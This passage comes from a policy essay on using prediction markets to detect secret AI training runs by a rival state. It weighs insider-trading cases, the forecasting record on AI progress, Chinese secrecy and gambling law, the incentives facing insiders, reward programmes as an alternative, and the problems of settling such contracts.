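That is plausible, but the copying isn't proof, because the later traders may have been reacting to the same news as the Orcas. There is also no public evidence that Venezuela or Iran acted on any of these bets. The automated accounts and big traders lost 1 to 2% on average, while the Orcas gained 132%. The averages may include many bets that weren't copied from anyone, but they don't suggest that professionals can reliably tell an insider from a gambler.

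The 52% success rate is a share of bets, and the share of warnings that prove right could be much lower. Suppose 50 people make long-shot bets on one attack that happens, and one person makes such a bet on each of 46 attacks that never come. About 52% of the bets win, but an observer who raised the alarm each time would be right once in 47 times. To judge the bets as a warning system, researchers would have to count separate events, and there have been few military operations of this kind.

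A subsidised market would have given a clearer signal. If Van Dyke had put his $33,034 into Contract B as described earlier, with Hanson's market maker, *b* set at $100,000 and an opening price of 10%, he would have raised the price to about 35%. He would have earned less, about $126,000 if he was right. A monitor would notice a jump of that size, but State X would notice it too.

### Do open states really leak more?

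Everyone prosecutors have charged in these cases comes from the United States or Israel. This is weaker evidence for the asymmetry than it seems, because there are several reasons why Chinese, Russian or Iranian insiders might trade without anybody hearing about it.

One is that a Chinese case may be harder for outsiders to detect. Polymarket says it flagged Van Dyke's trading to the American authorities and helped the investigators, who then published an indictment. If a Chinese officer bet on a secret naval operation, foreign researchers would see only an anonymous wallet. Polymarket might never tell Beijing, and Beijing might punish the officer without telling anyone. Researchers have found suspicious wallets, but the wallets don't show their owners' nationalities. Mitts and Ofir suggest that those behind the February bets on Iran may have been foreigners. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective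 often could not trace money past companies that pool thousands of customers' funds, which would require a subpoena.

The choice of contracts also matters. American and Israeli soldiers knew about the raid and the strikes in advance because their own forces carried them out. Polymarket's customers were also eager to bet on these operations. A fair comparison would need equally popular contracts on secret operations by closed states.

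Deterrence and access probably do make a difference. The most serious charge against Van Dyke carries up to 20 years in prison, yet somebody with his knowledge might reasonably have thought he wouldn't be caught. The Israeli officer said he hadn't realised how serious his offence was. People who live under a harsher security service are less likely to make that mistake, and in China they would also have to get around controls on foreign websites and cryptocurrency. So open states probably leak more through these markets. The cases are good evidence that open states leak, but they can't show how much more, because they provide almost no evidence about closed states.

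These risks can also apply to Contract B, even though it concerns State X's secrets rather than the sponsor's. The sponsor's intelligence staff may know what State X is hiding. Suppose an American analyst reads an intercepted message about a hidden training run in State X. She can reach the market more easily than an engineer in State X can, and she risks prison rather than execution. If she buys, State X sees the price jump and learns that somebody has found out. It can then change its codes, move the evidence before the panel arrives and start looking for an informant.

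The sponsor could forbid its own staff to trade, but Van Dyke had signed secrecy agreements and allegedly traded anyway. To enforce a ban, the sponsor would have to check every trader's identity, which would probably scare off the engineer in State X. Kalshi checks identities, but Polymarket's international exchange does not.

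## How well AI progress can be forecast without insiders

If forecasters can predict a rival's AI capabilities from public facts, a sponsor has little reason to tempt insiders and take on the risks they bring. So far, forecasters have a fair record on benchmark scores, a short one on Chinese AI, and almost none on secret programmes.

### Benchmark scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, held a tournament on threats to human survival, with some questions about AI's progress over the next few years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have since settled. Both superforecasters and specialists underestimated how well language models would do on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks. The specialists had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

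These three errors reflect the same mistake, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all three results. But superforecasters, who have the best general forecasting records, did worse than the specialists, so a government that wants AI forecasts should probably not rely on superforecasters alone.

Forecasters did better in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores AI would reach by the end of that year. The figures in brackets include o3, a model OpenAI announced around the time the survey opened.

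| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

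On the four benchmarks scored as percentages, the median forecast was off by about 10 points on average. A forecast of no progress after o3 would have been off by about 30.

Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, and they forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected this to take longer. This suggests that the respondents' accuracy was not simply due to optimism in a year of fast progress.

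The worst forecasting error, on the hacking benchmark Cybench, matters most for monitoring. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny. They were wrong about the leading companies in 2025, but a laboratory in State X could easily withhold high scores for that reason.

Forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. OpenAI raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which respondents had given only a 30% chance. A similar question about persuasion was never resolved, because OpenAI dropped that category from its ratings.

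### Questions about Chinese AI

INFER, now the RAND Forecasting Initiative, took over Georgetown University's Foretell site. There seems to be no published assessment of its overall accuracy on Chinese AI, so we have to look at individual questions.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model* (2024) opened on 7 October 2024 and asked whether a Chinese organisation's model would reach the top three in Arena's user-voted rankings within 12 months. The 88 forecasters, who had better records than the site's average, gave a final forecast of 30%. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third on 23 January 2025, less than four months after the question opened.

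On Metaculus, a site where people state probabilities without betting, the crowd gave an 83% chance in *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). In *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027* (Metaculus, 2024), 37 forecasters gave a probability of 81%. In *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (Metaculus, 2024), 26 forecasters gave a 15% chance that a Chinese company would have trained such a model on rented American computers before 2025.

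| Question | Crowd forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory in China before 2026 | 83% | Yes | 0.03 |
| Frontier Chinese model before 2027 | 81% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Chinese frontier model trained on US cloud computers before 2025 | 15% | No | 0.02 |
| Chinese model in Arena's top three within 12 months | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |

The average Brier score is 0.14, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. But four questions are far too few to judge by, and the Arena question accounts for about 85% of the total score. The forecast on the second question also deserves little credit, because the question settled only five weeks after it opened. These forecasts may suggest that the crowd expected China to catch up but was surprised by how soon it did.

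Other questions have produced even less evidence. In May 2025 RAND asked forecasters how DeepSeek's best model would score on a composite of benchmarks at the end of the year (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score* (2025)), but an administrator later voided the question. Metaculus has asked whether a Chinese company will have trained a frontier model mainly on Chinese chips, such as Huawei's, before 2027. A spin-off question, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 85.00% on 2025-09-12* (2025), drew a forecast of 44%. The crowd's probability was therefore presumably close to 85% in September 2025, but neither figure shows how accurate the crowd was.

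### Betting on DeepSeek V4

Polymarket's contracts on DeepSeek's V4 model closely resembled Contract A. In the spring of 2026, traders could bet on whether the company would release the model by various deadlines. PolyPulse's *DeepSeek V4 released by March 15* shows a price of 3 cents, and its *DeepSeek V4 released by March 31* shows 33.5 cents. *DeepSeek V4 released by April 15* shows 61.5 cents. These prices come from undated snapshots, possibly from different days.

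All three deadlines passed without a release. Miller (2026), in *DeepSeek's New AI Model Challenges Anthropic's Market Position*, reported the launch on 24 April. The most popular guess was slightly early, but the last of these prices still implied a 38.5% chance of a release after 15 April. Traders did reasonably well, given that they mostly had only rumours and DeepSeek's past schedule to go on. However, this is only one event, regardless of how many contracts people traded on it.

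Even this simple event was awkward to settle. DeepSeek called its announcement a "preview release", according to the *'DeepSeek' directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's website. The contract rules in Struct's *Will DeepSeek V4 be released on or prior to April 24, 2026* excluded preview releases, so a trader could have predicted the day correctly and still lost money.

The early contracts attracted enough money to make their prices informative. Traders had exchanged $654,300 on the 15 March deadline, and Struct's *DeepSeek V4 released by April 15* lists 1,305 traders on the third contract. The market for DeepSeek's next large model, Polymarket's *Next DeepSeek Pro released by*, attracted much less at first. Soon after it opened, its October contract stood at 50% after $42 of trading, which was too little for the price to mean much.

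Markets on American companies have usually been busier, and they react quickly to public clues. The price of a contract on GPT-5.5 being released by 23 April 2026 rose from 64 to 93 cents within a week, after a leak from OpenAI's coding tool (Miller 2026, *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*). These markets can also overreact. According to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, for two weeks in March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, traders made xAI the favourite to have the best model at the end of the year, at 35%. Grok soon fell behind, while Google's Gemini rose gradually, long before Gemini 3 came out and alarmed OpenAI.

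### Bets by AI company staff

Some of this accuracy may come from insiders. OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets but has not revealed what the employee bet on, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

The same report describes an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, that flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspicious, on events including the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. In December, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, The Information reported.

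An account suspected of belonging to a Google insider made more than $150,000 betting on when Gemini 3 would launch, and later won 22 of 23 bets on Google's search rankings, according to Dubach. In May 2026 American prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer living in Switzerland, with insider trading and alleged that he ran the account (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The charges concern the search rankings, and the announcement doesn't mention Gemini. In September Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026)).

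The search case shows how an insider might keep a price up to date. Spagnuolo allegedly first bet on Kendrick Lamar as the year's most-searched person, then switched to the singer d4vd when Google's internal data changed, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026).

Most of the evidence of insider trading on release dates is circumstantial. Mitts and Ofir caution that an outsider cannot see a trader's whole portfolio, so a suspicious bet may be a hedge or part of a losing strategy. Still, given a confirmed dismissal and repeated clusters of new wallets, some AI company staff are very likely trading on release dates.

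Suspected insiders' trades may add little to a market's forecast. Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* describes a new wallet that bet $40,000 on the launch of OpenAI's browser and made $7,000. If its owner held the contracts until they paid out, they cost about 85 cents each on average. That price suggests traders already thought the launch very likely, and the suspected insider made about 15 cents per contract.

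A government would also gain little from learning about a model two days before its public release. Insiders have shown that they will sell this kind of information, but there is much less evidence that they will sell what a monitor would want, such as the abilities of a model that its developer has no plans to release.

### AI forecasters

By mid-2026 the best AI forecasters were about as good as the best humans. These AI forecasters are usually general models inside a program that makes them search, read and reason in stages. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI and human forecasters. The models improved quickly, and *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the median member of the public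 fell from second on the same benchmark in late 2024 to 22nd a year later.

Humans did slightly better in other tests. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, professional forecasters beat the bots, but Metaculus' main ranking leaves out specialised programs. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July, estimated that the best of these would score about 31 on Metaculus' scale, against 36 for the professionals, and that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. On that trend, the gap would have almost closed by December. In Metaculus' spring tournament, humans took the first two places and an AI built by the company Preseen came third. The same AI was 40th partway through the summer tournament, so a single ranking is weak evidence.

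Results from trading are harder to interpret. The founder of an AI forecasting company told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), ten models traded on Polymarket, some with real and some with simulated money. One model won 71.4% of its settled bets, but it made only 18 trades, so it won at most ten of 14 settled bets.

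*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed earlier claims of this kind and argued that people and AI do best together. That may be true, but price matters as much to a government as ranking. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources, whereas a team of human superforecasters might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need weeks. A ministry could ask such a system 200 questions about State X every morning for $1,600.

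This weakens the case for paying human outsiders to forecast in tournaments or markets. If a machine can quickly read every Chinese procurement notice, an amateur who has read only some of them has little information worth paying for. The founder with the $2 million said his system had already made the easy profits on Kalshi.

Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that trained humans are already close to the limit of how well anybody can forecast world events, because so much depends on chance. Whether AI forecasters level off near the best humans, as this argument implies, or get even more out of public facts, people can mainly contribute facts that AI cannot find. Even insiders can't eliminate some of the remaining error, since a laboratory often doesn't know whether its own next model will be ready by June.

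AI forecasters may not be as good at forecasting AI as they are at forecasting other subjects. The Metaculus tests use questions about things with long statistical records, such as the price of petrol in April and the global temperature in March. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty and so has a motive to doubt these forecasts, suspected that the question was too unlike the ones on which these systems had proved themselves. Superforecasters' results in the 2022 tournament give his suspicion some support.

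### Why Contract B has no track record

A sponsor could soon find out how much to trust forecasts on Contract A, because laboratories release models frequently and outsiders can test them on dozens of benchmarks. With a hundred questions a year about the results, the sponsor could compare superforecasters, specialists, markets and AI on the same events, and drop any that did badly.

Contract B would offer no such practice. To tell with reasonable confidence whether findings that the market prices at 10% actually happen 30% of the time, the sponsor would need about 25 separate contracts. If the panel reports on State X once a year, that would take 25 years.

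Even then, the sponsor would learn only how well people predict the panel's decisions. The Metaculus question about American cloud computers has this weakness. It settled as "no", so the crowd's 15% forecast earned an excellent score. If a Chinese company had secretly rented the computers through a foreign subsidiary, the question would probably still have settled as "no", and the forecasters would have received the same score even though the correct answer was "yes".

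Public forecasts can help a government estimate how large a secretly trained model could be. Forecasters can build a track record on the inputs to training, such as how many advanced chips State X will make or how much electricity a new data centre will draw. But the government still needs an inside source to learn whether anyone is training such a model.

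## Would insiders in a rival's AI programme trade?

The price of Contract B could reflect an insider's knowledge only if she chose to trade, and trading would risk her freedom as well as her savings. China is the obvious case to examine, because its laws are public and other governments badly want to know what its laboratories are doing.

### When a trade is worth the risk

An engineer in State X gains by trading only if

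*G* > *c* × *L* + *M*.

*G* is the profit she expects, *c* is the chance that State X catches her, and *L* is the most she would pay to avoid the punishment. *M* is the sum that would compensate her for betraying her country, employer and friends. Nobody can put exact figures on *L* or *M*, but we can still use the condition to estimate how large a market would have to be.

In the earlier example, an insider who was 90% sure that the panel would find a violation expected a profit of about $175,800. If we ignore *M* for now and assume State X has a 5% chance of catching her, the trade is worthwhile only if she considers the punishment less bad than losing $175,800/0.05, or about $3.5 million. In a market one-twentieth the size, her expected profit would be about $8,800, and the limit would fall to about $176,000. An engineer who earns $150,000 a year would lose $1.5 million in pay alone during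 a ten-year sentence.

The first calculation also assumes that she has $219,700 to stake. If she has only $10,000, she can move the price from 10% to about 18.6%. She would still make about $61,900 if right, but the sponsor would see a price of 18.6% when she believes the probability is 90%. Even a rich engineer would have trouble staking more, because Chinese residents may normally change only $50,000 worth of yuan into foreign currency each year, and may not do so to gamble. With $50,000 she could lift the price to about 45%.

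The table shows the highest value she could put on the punishment and still gain by trading, with *M* at zero.

| Her situation | Expected profit | 1% chance of capture | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited savings, 90% sure of a finding | $175,800 | $17.6 million | $3.5 million | $879,000 |
| $10,000 in savings, 90% sure | $54,700 | $5.5 million | $1.1 million | $273,000 |
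| Unlimited savings, 30% sure | $15,400 | $1.5 million | $307,000 | $77,000 |
| Market one-twentieth the size, 90% sure | $8,800 | $879,000 | $176,000 | $44,000 |

The third row describes someone who knows about the violation but doubts that the panel will find it in time.

Under the $100 limit that DARPA planned in 2003, she would make about $900 if she was right. With a 5% risk of punishment, the trade would be worthwhile only if she considered the punishment less bad than losing about $16,000.

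The insider's decision depends on what she believes *c* to be, and she may be badly wrong. If Van Dyke, the American soldier on trial, did make the Maduro bets, he either thought the risk was tiny or never calculated it. A sponsor could hope to find an equally careless insider in State X, but it couldn't rely on finding one.

*M* can also be negative. A researcher frightened by what her laboratory is building may want the world to know, and might accept a loss to make that happen. But she would achieve more by giving documents to an inspector than by nudging a price, so the market would mostly attract people who want the money.

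### Whether a bet counts as espionage

Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), officials can classify scientific and technological matters as state secrets if a leak might harm national security. The three levels are top secret, secret and confidential. All citizens, including those who work for private companies, have a duty to guard such secrets.

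The main danger to a trader is Article 111 of China's criminal code, which bans stealing, buying or illegally providing state secrets "or intelligence" for foreigners. Guidance issued by the Supreme People's Court in 2001 ties the sentence to the level of secrecy (reproduced in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used*).

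| What the person gave to foreigners | Sentence |
|---|---|
| A confidential item | Up to 5 years |
| One secret item, or at least three confidential ones | 5 to 10 years |
| One top-secret item, or at least three secret ones | 10 years to life |
| The most serious cases, with extreme harm to the state | Death possible |

Courts can also confiscate the offender's property. Article 113 of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2020) allows the death penalty for this offence if the harm or the circumstances are extremely grave.

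Buying a contract might count as "providing" intelligence, even though the buyer sends no document and describes no machine. There seems to be no public Chinese case on the point, but the court's guidance gives a prosecutor grounds to argue that it does. Under that guidance, "intelligence" includes any matter that concerns national security and isn't public. An item need not carry a secrecy mark if the buyer should have known that it was sensitive, and sending it over the internet counts as providing it.

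A prosecutor could argue that by trading she gave a foreign government the information it had set up the market to obtain. If an intelligence agency ran the market, he might also charge her under Article 110, on accepting a mission from an espionage organisation, which normally carries ten years to life. The American judge wouldn't let Van Dyke's lawyers use a similar argument as a defence to insider trading, and a Chinese court seems unlikely to be more lenient.

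People in technical jobs sell secrets despite these laws. In 2016 Chinese state television reported that a court had sentenced to death Huang Yu, a computer technician who had worked at a cryptography institute. He had sold about 150,000 documents to foreign spies for roughly $700,000. One bet on one training run would reveal far less, so his sentence doesn't show what a trader would get. But he took an enormous risk for only about three times what Contract B could pay.

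### Gambling and cryptocurrency

The gambling offence is minor by comparison. Article 303 in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) applies to people who organise gambling for profit, run a gambling house or gamble as a profession. Someone who places a single bet normally faces the police rather than a criminal court. 卢氏县人民政府's *行政复议决定书* (2025), a decision by the government of Lushi county in Henan province, concerns a man named Zhang who contested ten days' detention and a fine of 3,000 yuan for playing mahjong at 300 yuan a game.

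The current police penalties law, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Penalties for Violations* (2025), lets police confiscate gambling funds but bars them from punishing an offence they don't discover within six months. The time limit might save a trader from a fine, but it does not protect her from a charge under Article 111.

Gambling law would pose a greater risk to whoever runs the market than to the insider. The London law firm Kingsley Napley (2024) explains that China treats a foreign gambling website as criminal if people inside China can reach it, and that Chinese gambling cases have led to more Interpol alerts. The sponsor's contractors would therefore have to be careful about where they travel.

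China's ban on cryptocurrency is another obstacle. On 6 February 2026 eight Chinese authorities issued Notice No. 42, which replaced a similar ban from 2021. The notice classes activities related to virtual currencies as "illegal financial activities", according to Xinhua's *China tightens regulation of virtual currencies, real-world asset tokenization* (2026). Polymarket's international exchange uses stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency, for payment. *China Tightens Rules for Crypto, RWA Tokenization Included* (Yang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the ban covers stablecoins. Yang, Ge and colleagues think Chinese regulators could now pursue purely foreign companies that serve Chinese customers.

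Such transactions are also void, and each party bears its own losses (Liao, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Key Takeaways from Notice No.42*). If a dealer takes the engineer's yuan and sends her nothing, she can't sue.

The earlier ban did not stop everybody. The People's Bank of China conceded in *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading* that speculation had "resurged recently". So a determined engineer could probably still buy stablecoins, though buying them would itself be an offence, committed to prepare for a second one.

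### Getting the money in and out

She must pay a dealer in yuan, receive the coins in a digital wallet, reach a foreign website through software that hides her location, place the bet, and eventually turn the winnings back into money she can spend, all without leaving a trail. An investigator who connects her to the wallet once can read her whole betting history on the blockchain. If the market checks identities, her name is also on file with a foreign company, which State X might hack.

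Police in the region have had mixed success with such cases. *Easy money or risky business?* (Mycroft, 2026) reports that residents of Hong Kong, which has its own legal system, were still betting on Polymarket and Kalshi in June 2026 despite official warnings. Lawyers told the South China Morning Post that the authorities there would find it hard to gather evidence and prosecute. But *South Korea Sends 18 Polymarket Traders to Prosecutors* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that one provincial cyber unit booked 26 users of Polymarket, which South Korea blocks, and sent 18 of them to prosecutors over bets worth 17.6 billion won.

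Mainland police can track a gambler's bets on an ordinary betting site. Global Times' *China's cybersecurity authority unveils 10 cases highlighting crackdown* (2026) reports that police counted 133 football bets and 379 bets on card games by a man named Liang. A security service looking for a spy would have more staff and fewer limits than police investigating gambling.

Colleagues might also turn her in. The China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) offers rewards to people who report espionage, so even a friend in Hong Kong who places the bet for her could turn her in for one.

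An insider in China can't easily go abroad to bet or to spend the winnings. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to leave the country (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). Some employers were asking researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. People with official access to state secrets also face travel limits for a period after they leave their jobs (Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection*).

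In September the government added exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Some executives' spouses and children now need approval too, even for short trips, according to 黃 (2026), *怕都跑去美國？* ("Afraid they'll all run off to America?"), though it is unclear how many families this covers. There seems to be no public account of how the laboratories monitor their employees' phones, but an employer that holds its employees' passports may well inspect their phones too.

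If she bets $10,000 and wins, she ends up with about $72,000 that she can't explain and may have to leave untouched for years. She would be sensible to value it at much less than that.

### Who knows which secret

At a large laboratory, hundreds of people may know when a model will come out, including engineers, salespeople, outside testers and customers with early access. If the price of Contract A jumped, State X would have hundreds of suspects and little reason to investigate, since it would soon announce the model anyway. Staff at American AI companies already appear to trade on this kind of knowledge, and some in State X might do the same for modest sums.

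In a secret training run, by contrast, the people with the best information have the strongest reason not to trade, because they are the easiest to identify. Managers can divide up the knowledge so that perhaps only a dozen people know that the run exceeds the agreed limit. If the price of Contract B then jumps from 10% to 90%, a security officer has twelve people to question. If he finds the trader half the time, *c* is 50%, and the trade is worthwhile only if she considers the punishment less bad than losing about $352,000.

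An insider could try to avoid notice by splitting her bet into small trades or by betting much less than she wants to. But if the security service can't distinguish her trades from a hobbyist's, the sponsor can't either.

Someone with only indirect evidence of the secret might be more likely to trade. Imagine a technician who sees that a supposed weather centre draws far too much power, and who puts the chance of a finding at 40%. She would stake about $40,500, move the price to 40% and expect a profit of about $31,100, less than a fifth of what the well-informed insider expects. However, if hundreds of other people could have noticed the same thing, her risk of punishment might be only 1%, and the trade would be worthwhile if she valued the punishment at less than $3.1 million. The sponsor would learn something useful from her trade, provided she could afford the stake.

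There is no public evidence that anyone in a closed state has made such a bet, but that proves little. Still, given the law and the small number of suspects, anyone who knows the whole secret seems unlikely to trade, so a sponsor should not read a quiet market as a sign that State X is honest.

### Other ways to buy the same knowledge

Governments already pay for secrets in other ways, often much more generously.

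| Method | Payment | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Contract B with a $100,000 market maker | Profit of up to about $220,000, for an equal stake | None |
| Rewards for Justice | Often up to $10 million, sometimes more | More than $250 million to over 125 people since 1984 |
| US securities whistleblower awards | 10 to 30% of the money collected, if penalties exceed $1 million | Largest award about $279 million, in 2023 |
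| CIA appeals to Chinese officials | Not public | Not public |
| Recruited agents | Negotiated case by case | Some great successes, some disasters |

Rewards for Justice is a State Department programme that pays for information on subjects such as terrorism and state-backed hacking. By its own figures, it has paid an average of about $2 million per person. One informant received $30 million in 2003 for revealing where Saddam Hussein's sons were hiding. The programme accepts tips through the anonymity network Tor, can pay in cryptocurrency and can relocate informants. Congress would probably have to add breaches of an AI agreement to the subjects the programme covers.

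The securities awards are less suitable as a model. They are funded by fines on the companies that were reported, and State X would hardly pay a fine to reward people who had informed on it. The awards do show that well-paid employees will report their employers when the reward is large and the law protects them from retaliation, but State X's employees would have the reward without the legal protection.

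The CIA has also appealed to Chinese officials directly. In October 2024 it published instructions in Mandarin for contacting it safely, and in May 2025 it released two videos in which officials lose faith in the Communist Party and contact the agency. It released another video, aimed at military officers, in February 2026. Outsiders can't tell how many people have responded, but presumably some have, since the agency keeps making the videos.

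A reward suits a poor insider better than a market does. Suppose the sponsor offered a reward of $230,300, the amount it was prepared to lose on Contract B. An engineer who was 90% sure of a finding would expect about $207,000 from the reward without staking any of her own money. If she had $10,000 in savings, she could expect only about $54,700 from the market. The sponsor could also pay the reward as soon as it had checked her documents, without waiting for the panel.

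An officer could also question her about where the run is taking place, how many chips it uses and who ordered it, and could test whether State X sent her. A market price would provide none of this information. The market's main advantage is that she never has to speak to anyone. It can also use the technician's suspicion about the electricity, which might be too vague for a reward programme to pay for.

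One recruited source, the Soviet radar engineer Adolf Tolkachev, photographed thousands of pages of secret documents for the CIA from 1979 to 1985. He had first approached the Americans in 1977, and the agency repeatedly turned him away because it feared a trap. He wanted to harm the Soviet system, but he also demanded a lot of money, partly as proof that the Americans valued his work. The CIA planned to smuggle him and his family out, but he declined. A former CIA officer probably betrayed him, and the Soviet Union executed him in 1986.

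Intelligence services can't always protect their sources. In 2017 The New York Times reported that China had killed at least a dozen of the CIA's sources between late 2010 and 2012 and imprisoned others. A market that didn't know who its traders were would at least have no list of them for a traitor to steal.

### What a sponsor owes the people it tempts

A government that uses Contract B to tempt insiders has a serious defence. A secretly trained model might endanger millions of people, including State X's own citizens, who had no say. The engineer is an adult, and nobody forces her to trade. If spying on a dangerous rival is ever justified, paying for the information can hardly be wrong in itself.

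This is a reasonable defence of recruiting agents, but a weaker defence of running a market. An intelligence service that recruits an agent has a duty to tell her honestly what she is risking, refuse to let her risk her life for something trivial, warn her if she is in danger, and try to get her and her family out. The sponsor of an anonymous market can do little more than publish a warning about the risks. If it learned from an intercepted message that State X was about to arrest a trader, it could reach her only through a public announcement, which would also reveal to State X that its messages weren't secure.

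The market maker will sell to anybody with the money, and the sponsor also cannot tell who is accepting its offer. An officer who meets a source, by contrast, may notice that she is desperate, in debt or nineteen years old, and decide to leave her alone.

The market also endangers people who never trade. A hobbyist in another country might put $50,000 on Contract B because of a rumour and raise the price to 45%. The security service in State X can't know that he was guessing, so it may question the twelve people who know about the run. If its interrogators can extract false confessions, one of the twelve may go to prison for the hobbyist's bet. An intelligence service can endanger bystanders too, but it doesn't usually publish information that would prompt the other side to look for a leak.

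These objections are weak against Contract A if it covers models that State X is about to release anyway, because the secret is minor and will soon be public. For Contract B, a sponsor willing to pay for insiders' knowledge should pay them directly, through people who can question them and try to protect them. The sponsor could still run the market for outsiders, but it would have to exclude State X's citizens.

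## How a bet on a secret can be settled

Contract B pays only if the panel finds a violation in time, so the better State X hides a violation, the less the contract is worth.

### What a hidden violation is worth to an insider

If the panel never reports violations that didn't happen, the chance of a payout is *v* × *d*. Here *v* is the probability that State X is cheating, and *d* is the probability that the panel will find out in time if it is. The insider in the earlier example put the chance of a payout at 90% and expected to make about $175,800. Suppose instead that she is certain of the violation but gives the panel only a 20% chance of finding it by the date. Her expected profit is now

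100,000 × [0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9)],

or about $4,400. The best price for her to aim for is 20%. If she pushed it to 90% to raise the alarm, she would lose about $131,800 on average.

The table shows her best trade when she is certain of the violation and the contract opens at 10%.

| Chance that the panel finds it in time | Best price to aim for | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | $175,800 |
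| 50% | 50% | $51,100 |
| 20% | 20% | $4,400 |
| 10% | 10% (no trade) | nothing |
| 5% | 5% (bets against a finding) | $1,700 |

In the last row, someone who knows that State X is cheating makes money by pushing the price down. The sponsor would see the price fall and might well feel reassured.

### When the official source stays silent

In 2006 TradeSports, the Irish betting exchange, offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a test missile by the end of July. North Korea launched seven on 4 July. But the missile also had to leave North Korean airspace, and the rules named the US Department of Defense as the source for confirming this, according to a reader's letter in National Review. *When a Nork Missile Launch is Not a Nork Missile Launch* (skirchner, 2006) reported that the American military would say only that the missiles had landed in the Sea of Japan. The exchange wanted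 official confirmation that the missiles had crossed the 12-mile limit and refused to rely on any other source.

The confirmation never came, so the contract expired at zero and people who had correctly predicted the launch lost their money. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2006) observed that such a market now predicted whether the Pentagon would acknowledge a launch rather than whether one would happen. Peter (2006), in *Tradesports Claim Definition*, thought the exchange should have limited the damage to its reputation by paying both sides.

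Contract B would be more vulnerable to this. If the sponsor learned of a secret training run from an intercepted message, it might keep the message from the panel to protect its source. The panel would then find nothing, and the insider would lose her stake even though the sponsor knew she was right.

Confirmation that comes after a contract's deadline can do as much harm as no confirmation. Strategy, a company that holds a large stock of bitcoin, sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May 2026 and disclosed the sale on 1 June. Polymarket had a contract on whether the company would sell any by 31 May. The price of a "yes" share jumped from 10 cents to about 80 on the news, then fell below 1 cent when Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count. The contract settled as "no". The investment firm Galaxy (2026), which held "yes" shares, called the note a retroactive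 change of rules.

Inspectors will normally find a secret training run months after it ends, so Contract B needs two dates, one for the run and a later one for the finding. The second date is easy to add if this is done before trading starts.

### "Significant training run"

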